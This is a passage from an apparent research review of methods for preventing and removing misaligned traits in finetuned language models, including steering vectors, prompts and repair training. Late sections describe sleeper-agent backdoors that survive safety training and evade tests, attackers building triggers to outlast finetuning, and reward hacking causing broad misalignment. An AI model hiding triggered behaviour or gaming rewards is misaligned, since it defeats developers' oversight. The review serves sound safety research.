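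The losses in the Grant study show how well this account fits each method. The malice prompts raised the typical probability of a token from about 2.5% to 3.5%, whereas steering with the malice vector at ε = 2 lowered it to about 1.9%. A random vector of the same length raised the loss to 3.938, almost as much as the malice vector did, so most of the increase probably comes from disturbing the model's activations in general.

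Steering lowers the loss only up to about ε = 1, and the loss is lowest at ε = 0.75. The protection, however, keeps improving up to at least ε = 9.

### Why the push changes direction where the loss is lowest

The loss and the push are closely related, as a short derivation shows. Since steering adds εv at every token, a tiny increase dε moves every activation hₜ by v dε and changes the loss by (∂L/∂hₜ) · v dε through each token. Adding up the tokens gives

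dL/dε = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ) · v

The total push along v is the negative gradient, −dL/dε. When adding a little more of the vector would lower the loss, the push is positive and training moves the activations towards malice. The push is zero where the loss is lowest. Beyond that point, adding more of the vector raises the loss, so the push is negative and training moves the activations away from malice.

The lowest point of the loss therefore shows how much of the vector best fits the data, given the model's current weights. If steering adds more than that, the loss rises and training pushes the model in the opposite direction to offset the excess. Grant and colleagues describe these two effects as the same event.

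This relation holds exactly for the total push. The cosine C gives every token equal weight, however large its gradient, so it changes sign near the lowest point of the loss but not exactly at it. On the clean model, C crossed zero at about ε = 0.56, while the measured loss was lowest at ε = 0.75. The researchers checked the relation on 44 curves covering two vectors, two datasets and four prompt conditions.

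In the same measurements, the loss with the three malice prompts in place was lowest at ε = 0.25. By this measure, the clean model needs about 0.75 units of the vector to fit the malicious data, and the prompts supply about two thirds of that. Steering at ε = 2 supplies more than twice the amount needed.

During training, the weights adapt to the excess. In a steered run on the Heavy data, the cosine with the vector present moved towards zero, from −0.0226 to −0.0040. The model's own activations first moved away from malice and then stayed roughly in place. This balance depends on the vector. When the researchers removed it and measured the cosine on the same weights, the cosine had risen from 0.0122 to 0.0308. The malicious data would therefore push the steered model towards malice more consistently than they pushed the clean model, which suggests that the protection may not survive further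 training on such data without steering.

The balance can also fail. At ε = 100, the activations moved more than 800 units along the malice axis, compared with about 7 at ε = 2, and the model's answers became incoherent.

### A toy model of prevention and removal

A toy model with a single adjustable number, w, shows why overshooting matters. It is an illustration and not a result from any of these studies. Suppose that the model gives a malicious answer with probability

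σ(w) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ)

A clean model with w = −4 is malicious about 2% of the time, and a trait-trained model with w = 4 about 98% of the time. During training, a defence adds b to w, so the probability becomes σ(w + b). If a share q of the training answers is malicious, the average loss is

L = −q log σ(w + b) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(w + b))

and the push on w is

−dL/dw = q − σ(w + b)

Training raises w if the data are more malicious than the defended model, and lowers w if they are less malicious.

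Suppose first that every training answer is malicious, so q = 1, and that the defence is strong, with b = 8. The push on the clean model is 1 − σ(4), or 0.018, compared with 0.982 without the defence. The push on the trait-trained model is 1 − σ(12), or about 0.000006. Neither model moves much, so the clean model doesn't acquire the trait and the trained model keeps it. No model can be malicious more than 100% of the time, so the push can never become negative, and a larger b would not help.

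Now suppose that 90% of the answers are malicious and the defence is weaker, so q = 0.9 and b = 4. The push on the clean model is 0.9 − σ(0) = 0.4, so w rises. The push on the trait-trained model is 0.9 − σ(8) ≈ −0.1, so w falls. Both models stop where σ(w + 4) = 0.9, at w ≈ −1.8. Once the developer removes the defence, each model is malicious about 14% of the time.

| Training | Probability of malice, clean start | Probability of malice, trait-trained start |
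|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| q = 1, b = 8, moderate training | about 0.02 | 0.98 |
| q = 0.9, no defence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| q = 0.9, b = 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In this example, the defence with b = 8 is better at prevention, but only the defence with b = 4 removes any existing maliciousness, because the model with that defence is more malicious than its training data. To remove a trait, the added prompt or vector has to make the model express the trait more strongly than the training data do.

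Steering behaves much like the second case. On the Heavy data, its effect on the final malice score depended on the intensity. At each intensity that Grant and colleagues tried from both starting points, steering lowered the score by nearly the same amount whether the model started out clean or very malicious.

The formula from Wichers and colleagues similarly predicts that training lowers a trait only if the prompted model expresses it more strongly than the data do. A model that already scores above 90 for malice has little room to exceed the data, which may be why prompts barely reduced malice when Grant and colleagues tried them on a model that started out very malicious.

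The toy model assumes that the defence adds the same b to any model, but an instruction to be cruel may change little in a model that is already cruel. If real prompts added a constant, they should remove more malice from moderately malicious models than they do. The toy model also uses the same w with and without the defence, whereas a real model can learn to behave differently when the prompt is present, which may explain some of the apparent protection. The toy model also treats malice as either present or absent and cannot become incoherent. A real steering vector changes much else besides malice, as the loss under the random vector shows.

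### Does changing the push change the outcome?

So far, the evidence shows only that the push and the outcome tend to change together. To test whether the push matters, Grant and colleagues altered it during training. At every layer and every token, they took the part of −∂L/∂h that lies along the malice vector and changed it in one of three ways:

- *attenuate*: make it point away from malice, keeping its size;
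- *amplify*: make it point towards malice, keeping its size;
- *neutralise*: set it to zero.

They left the rest of the gradient unchanged. These runs made one pass through the Heavy data instead of three, so their scores are not comparable with those from the main experiments.

| Defence on the clean model | Gradient unaltered | Attenuate | Amplify | Neutralise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
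| Steering, ε = 2 | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Bank of three prompts | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Forcing the push away from malice kept an undefended model from becoming malicious, and forcing it towards malice overrode both defences. Making the same changes along a random direction left the undefended model's malice score between 90.2 and 91.8. Forcing the push towards malice even made a model trained on harmless data malicious, with a score of 97.7, although many of its answers were no longer coherent. The direction of the push can therefore determine whether a clean model learns the trait.

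The prompts cannot work simply by bringing the push along the vector close to zero. Neutralising, which removes that part of the gradient entirely, made almost no difference without a defence, so a model can learn malice through other directions. The prompts protected the model just as well when the researchers added neutralising.

Under steering, neutralising raised malice from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below the 90 measured without a defence. By this measure, roughly 30% of steering's protection depends on the reversed push along the malice vector, and the rest comes from something else.

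Forcing the sign is also much cruder than either defence, because it gives every token the same sign at every step. In a normal run, some tokens push towards malice and others away from it, so they partly cancel out. When the researchers forced attenuation for three passes, the activations drifted hundreds of units along the malice axis and the model produced gibberish.

All of these runs started from the clean model, so they only show what controls learning a trait. The evidence on removal is that the cosine is strongly negative under steering and that steering removes the trait. A more direct test would be to neutralise the push while steering a trait-trained model. If the reversed push is what removes the trait, steering should then remove less of it.

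It is still unclear what the rest of each defence consists of. Grant and colleagues analysed the whole change that each defence makes to the gradient. A single direction accounted for 65% of the change's squared size under steering and 39% under prompting. But even under steering, that direction was only loosely related to the malice vector, and at most about 8% of the total change lay along the vector.

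They also tested whether a prompt is equivalent to a vector. They measured the average shift that the prompts cause in the activations at each of the 28 layers, then added those shifts as vectors. This defence worked, limiting malice to 13.0 on the Heavy data, compared with 31.6 for the prompts. But its gradient had an average cosine of only 0.43 with the prompts' gradient, while the undefended gradient had 0.67. Two defences can therefore have similar effects on a clean model but train it in quite different ways.

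### What this suggests about other preventive methods

The same reasoning can also apply to filtering, penalties and blocking, the other methods for protecting a clean model. The experiments described so far did not test these methods on models already trained to express a trait, so the claims below are inferences from how the methods work.

**Filtering** out malicious examples prevents them from making a model more malicious, but does not itself make the model less malicious. The remaining examples reduce the trait only if they show good behaviour in situations where the model would otherwise behave badly. If they are ordinary programming tasks, for example, a model that already gives malicious personal advice may continue to do so.

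**A penalty for moving away from the starting model** could protect the trait. The penalty is zero as long as the model behaves as it did at the start, so any reduction in malice adds to the loss. Preference training can also preserve the trait, because its formula gives the best model's probabilities as the starting model's multiplied by a factor that approaches 1 for every answer as β grows. A developer who still has the clean model could use it as the reference instead, but this would pull the trained model away from anything useful it had learned since, as well as from the trait.

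**Blocking a direction** during training can fail for a different reason. With the trait direction u blocked, the loss doesn't depend on h's component along u. The gradient with respect to h therefore has no component along u, so training doesn't teach the weights that produce h's component to stop producing it. The trait may come back when the developer lifts the block. While the block is in place, if it makes the model less malicious, the loss on malicious data will rise again, and training may teach the model to be malicious through other directions.

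Bhalla and colleagues came closest to testing this when they applied reward shaping to a Llama model that was already sycophantic. The model scored high on sycophancy tests before preference training, and the training changed its score only slightly. Reward shaping returned the score to roughly its level before preference training. Increasing λ further did not lower the score any more, and eventually made the model less accurate on general tests.

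Reward shaping failed here to remove a trait that the model already had, though in principle it can overshoot. The researchers attribute the failure to too few clear examples of sycophancy in the data. Preference training learns from the difference between two answers, so if both flatter the user equally, subtracting a flattery score from each leaves that difference unchanged.

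## Where does preventative steering fail?

Preventative steering fails most clearly on hallucination, the tendency to make up facts. Grant and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one trait at a time, then trained each resulting model on the same data again with steering. The second round lowered the score for every trait except hallucination. For example, the score for pirate talk fell from 87.9 to 12.9, and the score for writing in capitals fell from 97.8 to 25.1.

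Steering barely prevents hallucination either. Undefended training on invented answers raised the clean model's hallucination score from 20.4 to 99.3. With steering at ε = 9, which held malice to 2.8, hallucination reached 86.0. A bank of two prompts held it to 60.7. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a smaller model from a later generation, hallucination ended at 98.5 with steering at ε = 3, 99.4 with a random vector and 99.2 with no defence. Prompting held it to 56.3.

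Steering at a different layer does not solve the problem. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four layers earlier and also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. At ε = 3, the hallucination score stayed at 70 or above on all three models.

### Why might hallucination be different?

For Qwen3-4B, Grant and colleagues found that even without steering, the invented answers pushed the clean model's activations away from the hallucination direction at all five layers tested. They suggest that steering failed because there was no push towards the trait for it to reverse.

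This can't be the whole explanation. On Qwen2.5-7B, the data did push the activations towards hallucination and steering reversed that push, but the model learned to hallucinate anyway. Steering also removed malice from a model that already expressed it, even though the data no longer pushed the model towards malice.

Another possibility is that the vector captures something other than hallucination. The instructions used to produce it tell the model to make up a plausible answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, so the two sets of answers may differ partly in whether the model answers at all. The audit by Tang and colleagues fits this idea, because steering with the hallucination vector changed the refusal rate on harmful requests much more than it changed hallucination. Neither study tests the idea directly.

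Steering can still prevent hallucination, however. In one experiment, researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. Learning unfamiliar facts can make a model more willing to state things it doesn't know. Steering at ε = 1.25 kept hallucination at about the clean model's level of 20, but the model learned fewer of the facts. It answered 79% of questions about them correctly with steering, compared with 93% without steering and about 6% before training.

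That experiment added vectors at every layer, while Grant and Tang's groups each steered a single layer. Its training answers were also meant to be true, so hallucination was a side effect of training rather than something the data directly demonstrated. Either difference could explain the better result. The experiment also did not start from a model that already hallucinated heavily, so it is not evidence that steering can remove the trait.

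### When the vector is faulty

Adding a persona vector during training did not protect Qwen3-4B against malice, because the vector extracted beforehand did not represent malice. Computing a persona vector requires answers that show the trait, but Qwen3-4B refused almost every time Grant and colleagues told it to be evil. The judge found no malice in any of its 1,000 answers, so no pair of answers passed the filter. The resulting vector separated refusals from normal answers, and adding it to the model's activations produced incoherent text instead of malice.

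The researchers solved this by using text from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had given evil answers. They ran 759 pairs of its answers through Qwen3-4B and computed the vector from Qwen3-4B's activations. Adding this vector to the clean model raised its malice score to 42.8. Using the vector during training on malicious data limited the score to 42.2 at ε = 2, compared with 90.4 without a defence.

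Extraction can also fail because a model is not capable enough. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes attempts to extract vectors from early versions of OLMo-3 7B. After about 4 billion tokens of training, the model's answers to the evil instructions were incoherent. After about 8 billion, they were coherent but not evil enough to pass the filter.

A trait-trained model probably has the reverse problem. The filter also requires answers that score low for the trait, and a model that scores above 90 for malice even when it isn't prompted to be malicious would rarely produce them. Someone who no longer has the clean model might also need to use another model's answers, though a vector computed this way might work less well in a heavily finetuned model.

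One way to check a vector is to add it to the clean model and see whether the trait appears. This would have exposed the faulty malice vector, but it can also reject a good one. When Grant and colleagues added the pirate vector for Qwen3-4B to the clean model at ε = 3, it produced almost no pirate talk (a score of 0.1). But adding it at the same intensity during training cut the final pirate score from 95.2 to 2.5.

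### Malice on other models

Steering protected the other three models less well than it protected Qwen2.5-7B, even with a working vector. The table shows malice scores for initially clean models after training on the Heavy data. The matched settings come from the rule based on learning to write in capitals, applied to each model separately.

| Model | No defence | Steering, matched | Prompting, matched | Steering, ε = 9 |
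|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.7 | 33.3 (ε = 2) | 31.6 (3 prompts) | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 42.2 (ε = 2) | 2.2 (1 prompt) | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.6 | 62.5 (ε = 3) | 64.1 (10 prompts) | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 55.8 (ε = 6) | 0.9 (1 prompt) | 23.1 |

The matched comparison is somewhat unfair to steering because the available settings did not match exactly. On Llama, for example, the steered model learned 97% of the capitals and the prompted one 83%. A single fixed prompt kept malice below 3 on every model (0.9 on Qwen2.5-14B). But even stronger steering, at ε = 9, did as well only on Qwen2.5-7B, the model on which the researchers had developed their settings, and it lowered coherence on Llama from 90.6 to 78.6.

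These results suggest that steering may not remove malice well from every model. Grant and colleagues ran their removal experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, where steering at a given intensity removes about as much malice as it prevents. If this also holds for Llama and Qwen2.5-14B, steering would leave considerable malice in them even at ε = 9. It might still remove more than prompting, since a prompt that prevents malice well doesn't necessarily remove it well.

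### Vectors for another trait

A developer may not know which trait a dataset will teach, or may have a vector only for a related one. Grant and colleagues tested whether the vectors for malice and sycophancy could replace each other on a clean model:

| Training data | Vector | Final score for the trait in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | None | 91.7 |
| Malicious | Malice, ε = 1.5 | 44.5 |
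| Malicious | Sycophancy, ε = 5 | 81.4 |
| Sycophantic | None | 94.1 |
| Sycophantic | Sycophancy, ε = 1.5 | 56.2 |
| Sycophantic | Malice, ε = 5 | 59.2 |

The malice vector protected against sycophancy, but only at a much higher intensity than the sycophancy vector needed. The sycophancy vector gave little protection against malice at any intensity tested. The two vectors have similar lengths, so a difference in length does not explain the asymmetry.

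Preventative steering may also fail when the context changes, even if the vector targets the right trait. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors added to finished models and found that the traits appeared much less strongly in summaries and emails than results in the vectors' original settings would suggest. This does not show that vectors added during training have the same weakness, but both uses depend on the vector representing the trait in the text being processed.

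### What strong steering costs

Raising the intensity can compensate for weak protection, but it may also block harmless learning, as it did with the malicious answers in capitals. The size of this side effect depends on the traits. When Grant and colleagues trained the model on pirate talk in capitals, steering against pirate talk at ε = 1.5 also reduced the capitals from 86% to 2%. But when they trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, steering against the capitals at ε = 1 blocked them almost completely and left the Spanish score at 95.1. Prompting blocked both the Spanish and the capitals with every prompt bank tested. Steering is therefore sometimes more selective than prompting, but developers have to test it on the skill they want the model to learn.

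Steering at extreme intensities, between 100 and 5,000, reduced the coherence score to 0.0. Steering can also push a trait below the clean model's level, which is a milder problem. This does no harm with malice, which starts at zero, but some traits are useful in moderation. Undefended training on optimistic answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's optimism score from 77.7 to 88.7. With steering at ε = 2, the score was 67.5, and with prompting it was 78.5, close to the clean level. When Grant and colleagues trained an already optimistic model on the same data again with steering, its score fell to 72.1, also below the clean level. A developer who wants to restore the original personality would need to adjust the intensity.

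Preventative steering can change a model even when the training data doesn't show the trait and wouldn't have changed the model by itself. When researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while finetuning it on correct medical answers, its sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their normal levels to about zero, though these drops may be welcome for those two traits.

### Effects on knowledge and refusals

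Steering seems to preserve general knowledge well. The usual test is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. In a preliminary experiment with finetuning on correct medical answers, the model steered with the malice vector at ε = 3 scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 72.4 for the clean model and 68.8 for the model finetuned without steering. Steering did not impede the medical training either, since the rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% in both finetuned models.

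MMLU does not measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so Tang and colleagues tested models on three sets of such requests. They first trained three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while steering against the trait in the data, at intensities from 0 to 3. HarmBench gives the share of requests where an attack gets harmful help, and StrongREJECT grades the answers against a rubric. They used XSTest to measure how often each model complied with unsafe requests.

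Steering against hallucination greatly reduced the success of attacks:

| Model | HarmBench success, no steering | HarmBench success, ε = 3 | Hallucination score, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

Most of the change had happened by ε = 1.25, where every model still scored above 96 for hallucination. StrongREJECT scores also fell, but on XSTest the smaller Qwen model still complied with roughly 25–30% of unsafe requests, and the larger one with 37–43%.

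Steering may have done this partly by undoing damage from the training data. Without steering, HarmBench attacks succeeded 43 to 53 percentage points more often against the models trained on hallucinated answers than against those trained on sycophantic ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and that steering counteracted this. Measuring refusals after steering during training on harmless data would help to show how much of the effect came from undoing that damage.

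More refusals are not always an improvement, because a model may also be refusing harmless requests. XSTest was designed to detect this, but the audit used only its unsafe requests, so it does not show whether the steered models also began to refuse harmless ones.

Sycophancy steering produced smaller changes, and the test results were mixed. On Llama, steering raised HarmBench success from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with XSTest's unsafe requests fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench success stayed at 48%, StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Each setting had only one training run and the researchers gave no confidence intervals, so the small changes may be chance. The drops under hallucination steering are much less likely to be chance, since they appeared on all three models.

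In each of these experiments, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across the intensities, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. A developer who checked only MMLU and coherence would have missed the changes in refusal, whether good or bad.

### Can a measurement before training predict failure?

Grant and colleagues propose using the gradient cosine to test, without any training, whether steering will protect a model. The test takes one forward and backward pass over a few hundred examples. A positive cosine indicates a push towards the trait. If the cosine is positive without steering and negative with it, the test predicts that steering will protect the model.

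The table shows three correct predictions and three wrong ones, all for clean models:

| Model and training data | Cosine without steering | Cosine with steering | Final trait score without → with steering | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, pirate talk | 0.1947 | −0.1406 | 95.2 → 2.5 | right |
| Qwen3-4B, hallucination | −0.1406 | −0.1820 | 99.2 → 98.5 | right |
| Qwen2.5-7B, malice (sycophancy vector) | 0.0122 | 0.007 | 91.7 → 81.4 | right |
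| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 0.0090 | −0.044 | 99.3 → 86.0 | wrong |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | −0.0013 | −0.0233 | 94.2 → 37.1 | wrong |
| Qwen2.5-7B, speaking Spanish | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 79.2 → 0.0 | wrong |

(The cosines for Qwen3-4B average the gradient over tokens before comparing it with the vector, so their sizes are not comparable with the others.)

The Spanish result depends on an unlucky choice of intensity. The cosine was slightly positive at ε = 2 but negative at ε = 1.5 (−0.0923) and ε = 3 (−0.0534), which measuring several intensities would have revealed. The same check would not have helped with hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B, where the cosine turned negative at about ε = 1.14 and was strongly negative at the intensity used for training.

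The size of the change in the cosine also doesn't reliably predict how well steering protects a model. With malicious data, steering moved the cosine about twice as far on Llama as on Qwen2.5-7B but protected Llama less.

The test predicts success no better than two simpler rules. The study includes 12 combinations of a model and a trait in which steering used a vector for that same trait. If a drop of at least 20 points counts as success, the test is right in nine of them. Predicting that steering always works would be right in ten, since only the two hallucination runs failed. Predicting success whenever the cosine with steering is negative, regardless of the cosine without steering, would be right in nine.

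The cosine is more useful for rejecting an unsuitable vector. Before training, it indicated that the sycophancy vector would not protect against malice but the malice vector could protect against sycophancy. On malicious data, the cosine stayed positive with random vectors on all four models. If a vector passes this test, a short trial run is probably a better guide to how well it will protect the model, because steering's effect on malice appeared early in training.

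## Can further training on good examples remove the trait?

A developer without a working persona vector can still try the usual repair of training the finetuned model further on examples of the wanted behaviour. The training data can be answers for the model to imitate or judgements about which of its answers are better. In most experiments, a fairly short round of this training removes most of a broad trait from the model's answers to ordinary questions. It is less clear how much of the trait survives in other contexts and how easily it returns.

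### Why good examples push against the trait

Inoculation prompting does little for a trait-trained model because malicious data no longer surprise it. Good answers do surprise it, and the toy model with one adjustable number shows how much this matters. With only good answers and no defence, the push on w is minus the probability of malice:

−dL/dw = −σ(w)

For a trait-trained model with w = 4, the push is −0.98, close to the strongest possible. The strong defence on purely malicious answers gave the same model a push of about 0.000006.

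The push weakens as the probability of malice falls. If w moves at a speed equal to the push, the probability takes about 5 units of time to fall from 98% to 50%, 13 to reach 12%, and 63 to reach the clean model's 2%. Extrapolating from the early drop would therefore underestimate how long the rest takes.

The push comes from the target that training sets, which need not be the text in the dataset. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) demonstrates this with distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. Let z be the list of scores that the student assigns to all possible next tokens, and p the probabilities it computes from them. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the push on the scores is

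−∂L/∂z = t − p

where t is the target. In ordinary imitation, t is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for every other token. In distillation, t is the teacher's list of probabilities.

The researchers took 800 of the harmful examples that had made a student misaligned and trained the student on them again, this time with an aligned teacher. Misalignment fell to nearly zero, even though the text was the same. A developer who still has the clean model could use it as the teacher.

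In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a harmless answer earns one point more than a malicious one, the push on w in the toy model is −σ(w)(1 − σ(w)). At w = 4 this is only −0.018, because a model that is malicious 98% of the time rarely produces a harmless answer to reward. Imitation avoids this problem because the developer supplies the good answers.

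Preference training usually penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, which also makes an existing trait harder to remove. In the formula for the optimal model under this penalty, a given reward lowers the log-odds of malicious behavior by a fixed amount, wherever they start. If that amount is 4, a clean model goes from 2% malicious to 0.03%, but a trait-trained model only goes from 98% to 50%. Settings that keep a clean model safe may therefore be too weak to repair a malicious one.

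### How much data does a repair need?

Wang and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to repair the model by training it further on secure code in one run and on correct health advice in another, using four examples per step. After 35 steps, 0.1% of answers were still misaligned in the secure code run (a single ambiguous answer) and 0.5% in the health advice run.

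These figures come from 44 questions chosen to bring out misaligned behaviour. On a broader set of questions, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. Insecure code had also caused less misalignment than bad advice in the same study, so this was one of the easier models to repair.

After the repairs, the model trained on secure code was also less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original subject may reverse the earlier finetuning, while examples from another subject mainly suppress the broad malice. Someone who also wants to remove the narrow habit should therefore include good examples of the original task.

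Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared kinds of repair data more closely. Epifano started with three copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct finetuned on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, then trained each copy for 107 more steps on one of three kinds of repair data. This was one pass through 1,712 examples. The three repair datasets had similar amounts of answer text.

| Further training data | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical answers (0–100) |
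|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | 28.5% | about 22 |
| Corrected answers to the original medical questions | 2.4% | 75 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | 73 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | about 60 |

The corrections did not need to answer the same questions as the bad advice. This helps a developer who knows which subject the bad advice covered but cannot find the harmful examples. No repair fully restored the quality of the medical answers to the clean model's score of 85.5.

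Further training on ordinary chat removed almost half of the misalignment, even though the first round of training had contained as much chat as bad advice. Part of the reduction may therefore come from no longer training on the bad advice, so evaluations of repair methods need a control run on ordinary data.

### Does the content of the good examples matter?

Epifano also changed the bad data before the first round of training, and correcting bad answers lowered the misalignment rate more than deleting them did. Deleting a quarter of the bad medical answers lowered the rate from 28.5% to 26.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. Correcting the same answers lowered it to 19.5%. Deleting half of the bad answers lowered it to 26.3%, and correcting half lowered it to 14.1%.

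These runs started from a clean model, so they concern prevention rather than reversal. But they fit the idea that filtering removes a push towards the trait without pushing the model away from it.

When another model paraphrased a tenth of the bad answers but kept the bad advice, the misalignment rate was 29.6%, about the same as before. Epifano replaced a quarter of the bad answers with answers to questions about subjects such as bicycles and pets. Instructing the model that wrote these answers to be careful and avoid harm, rather than just to answer well, made no measurable difference.

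*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested an even wider range of repair data on three models, each misaligned with three different datasets. The second round of training used correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, or a self-recognition task. On average, all four brought misalignment close to its level before the first round. The researchers found partial evidence that the second round works better when it restores more of the abilities the model had lost.

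It is unclear why MMLU questions worked so well there when ordinary chat only partly removed the trait in Epifano's study. The studies used different models, data and amounts of training. Exam questions may also work better because they have correct answers, so training on them directly opposes the habit of giving wrong ones, whereas much ordinary chat has no right answer.

### Do quick repairs hold up?

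Rao and colleagues found an artefact that can make a repair look faster and more durable than it is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on the risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With the lengths matched, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. Comparisons of repair sets should therefore match the length of the answers as well as their number.

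Length probably does not explain Epifano's result. The model that wrote the corrections was told to keep each one within 25% of the original answer's length, and the chat examples had a similar spread of lengths. The repair still worked, but it used 1,712 examples rather than 40. Together, the two studies suggest that imitation can repair a misaligned model, but that claims of repair with a few dozen examples need stronger controls.

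The training method also matters. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) tested combinations of several methods for making a model unsafe and several for repairing it. The methods included low-rank adapters; IA3, which learns to rescale activations; and two kinds of preference training, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and ORPO. DPO trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and ORPO combines training on such pairs with imitation.

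Every repair method except DPO reduced the harm by a similar amount in models made unsafe with low-rank adapters or ORPO. In models made unsafe with IA3 or DPO, further training sometimes made them less safe. Repairs were also only partial on Gemma 2, a Google model that was harder to misalign, and they often made models slightly less useful. Preference training therefore has no clear advantage as a repair, even though it penalises bad answers directly.

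*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) tracked models of three sizes as finetuning made them misaligned and later realigned them. Harmfulness rose and then fell at every size, but the results suggest that model size could also affect how well realignment works. The models' descriptions of their own intentions changed along with their harmfulness, so realignment affected more than their answers to one set of test questions. However, these descriptions are still the models' own answers, so they can't prove that the trait is gone.

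### What a repair can leave behind

Good examples train against a trait only if they cover situations where the model would otherwise show it, so training on ordinary conversations may not reduce a trait that appears mostly in programming tasks.

*Conditional misalignment* tested this by finetuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. After training on 10,000 conversations, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard eight questions only 0.1% of the time. With a system prompt instruction to format answers like Python code, the rate was 0.41%, compared with 0% for GPT-4o without finetuning. Most of the misaligned answers under this prompt came from two of the questions.

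A little of the trait remains, in about ten of 2,400 answers. Another experiment in the same study mixed the good conversations with the insecure code from the start. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt. Training on good examples afterwards can therefore leave much less of a hidden trait than mixing them in, probably because with the mixture the model keeps learning to write insecure code until the end of training.

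Deliberately hidden behaviour can be harder to remove. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues introduced "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then to pursue a harmful goal. The 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* reports that this behaviour survived supervised finetuning, RLHF and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to bring out bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests while keeping the harmful behaviour.

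Good examples could still remove an ordinary trait despite this result. A broadly malicious model misbehaves on everyday questions, so training it on good answers to those questions counters the malicious behavior directly. A sleeper agent already answers those questions well, so the same training has almost nothing to correct.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies how further finetuning affects hidden triggers in models that use tools, describes the earlier evidence as mixed. Sufficiently aggressive finetuning weakens triggers in some settings, and other methods improve removal by bringing in weights from a clean model or by training against a simulated trigger. But attackers can design a trigger to survive several rounds of later finetuning. They choose harmful examples whose gradients point the same way as those of ordinary tasks, so ordinary training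 is less likely to undo the harmful behaviour.

### How quickly does the trait come back?

A model repaired with good examples can score the same as a clean model that never had the trait, yet still be easier to corrupt. To test for this, researchers could train both models on the same bad data and count how many steps each takes to reach a given level of the trait. If the repaired model gets there much sooner, some effect of the original finetuning survived the repair without showing in the model's answers.

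The toy model cannot predict whether a repaired model would relearn malice faster than a clean one. It has only one number, w, so a repaired model with w = −4 is identical to a clean one and relearns malice at the same speed. A real model has billions of weights, and two models can give the same answers with very different weights. For example, a repair could reduce the effect of the weights that produce malice without changing them much, so that a little bad data would bring the malice back.

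The experiment by Rao and colleagues comes closest to such a test. With answer lengths matched, they found that a repaired model can become misaligned again, and they saw similar trends with medical advice. But a clean model can become misaligned too, and without a clear comparison of how fast each one does so, the result does not show whether the first round of bad training left the repaired model more vulnerable. Epifano also leaves open whether the repair survives further training, even on harmless data.

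For a developer who expects more bad data, this gap matters more than the exact score after a repair. The gradient measurements on the steered Qwen model suggest that steering may have the same weakness.

### Prevention and repair in a production pipeline

Most of these experiments use small datasets built to make a model misbehave. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) is the main study of both prevention and repair in a realistic pipeline. It drew on the reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its own models. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. As models learned to hack, they also became misaligned more broadly.

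*Conditional misalignment* reports that after later RLHF, a model still misbehaved in some contexts but not in others, which MacDiarmid and colleagues called context-dependent misalignment. It also reports that inoculation during the original reinforcement learning, with prompts that presented hacking as acceptable, substantially reduced the broader misbehaviour.

The repair may be patchy because RLHF rewards the model only for answers it gives during that training. If the prompts are mostly conversations, the model can learn to be honest in conversation without changing how it behaves on long programming tasks. Adding such tasks to the repair data would train against the misbehaviour there too, provided that the reward model can detect it.

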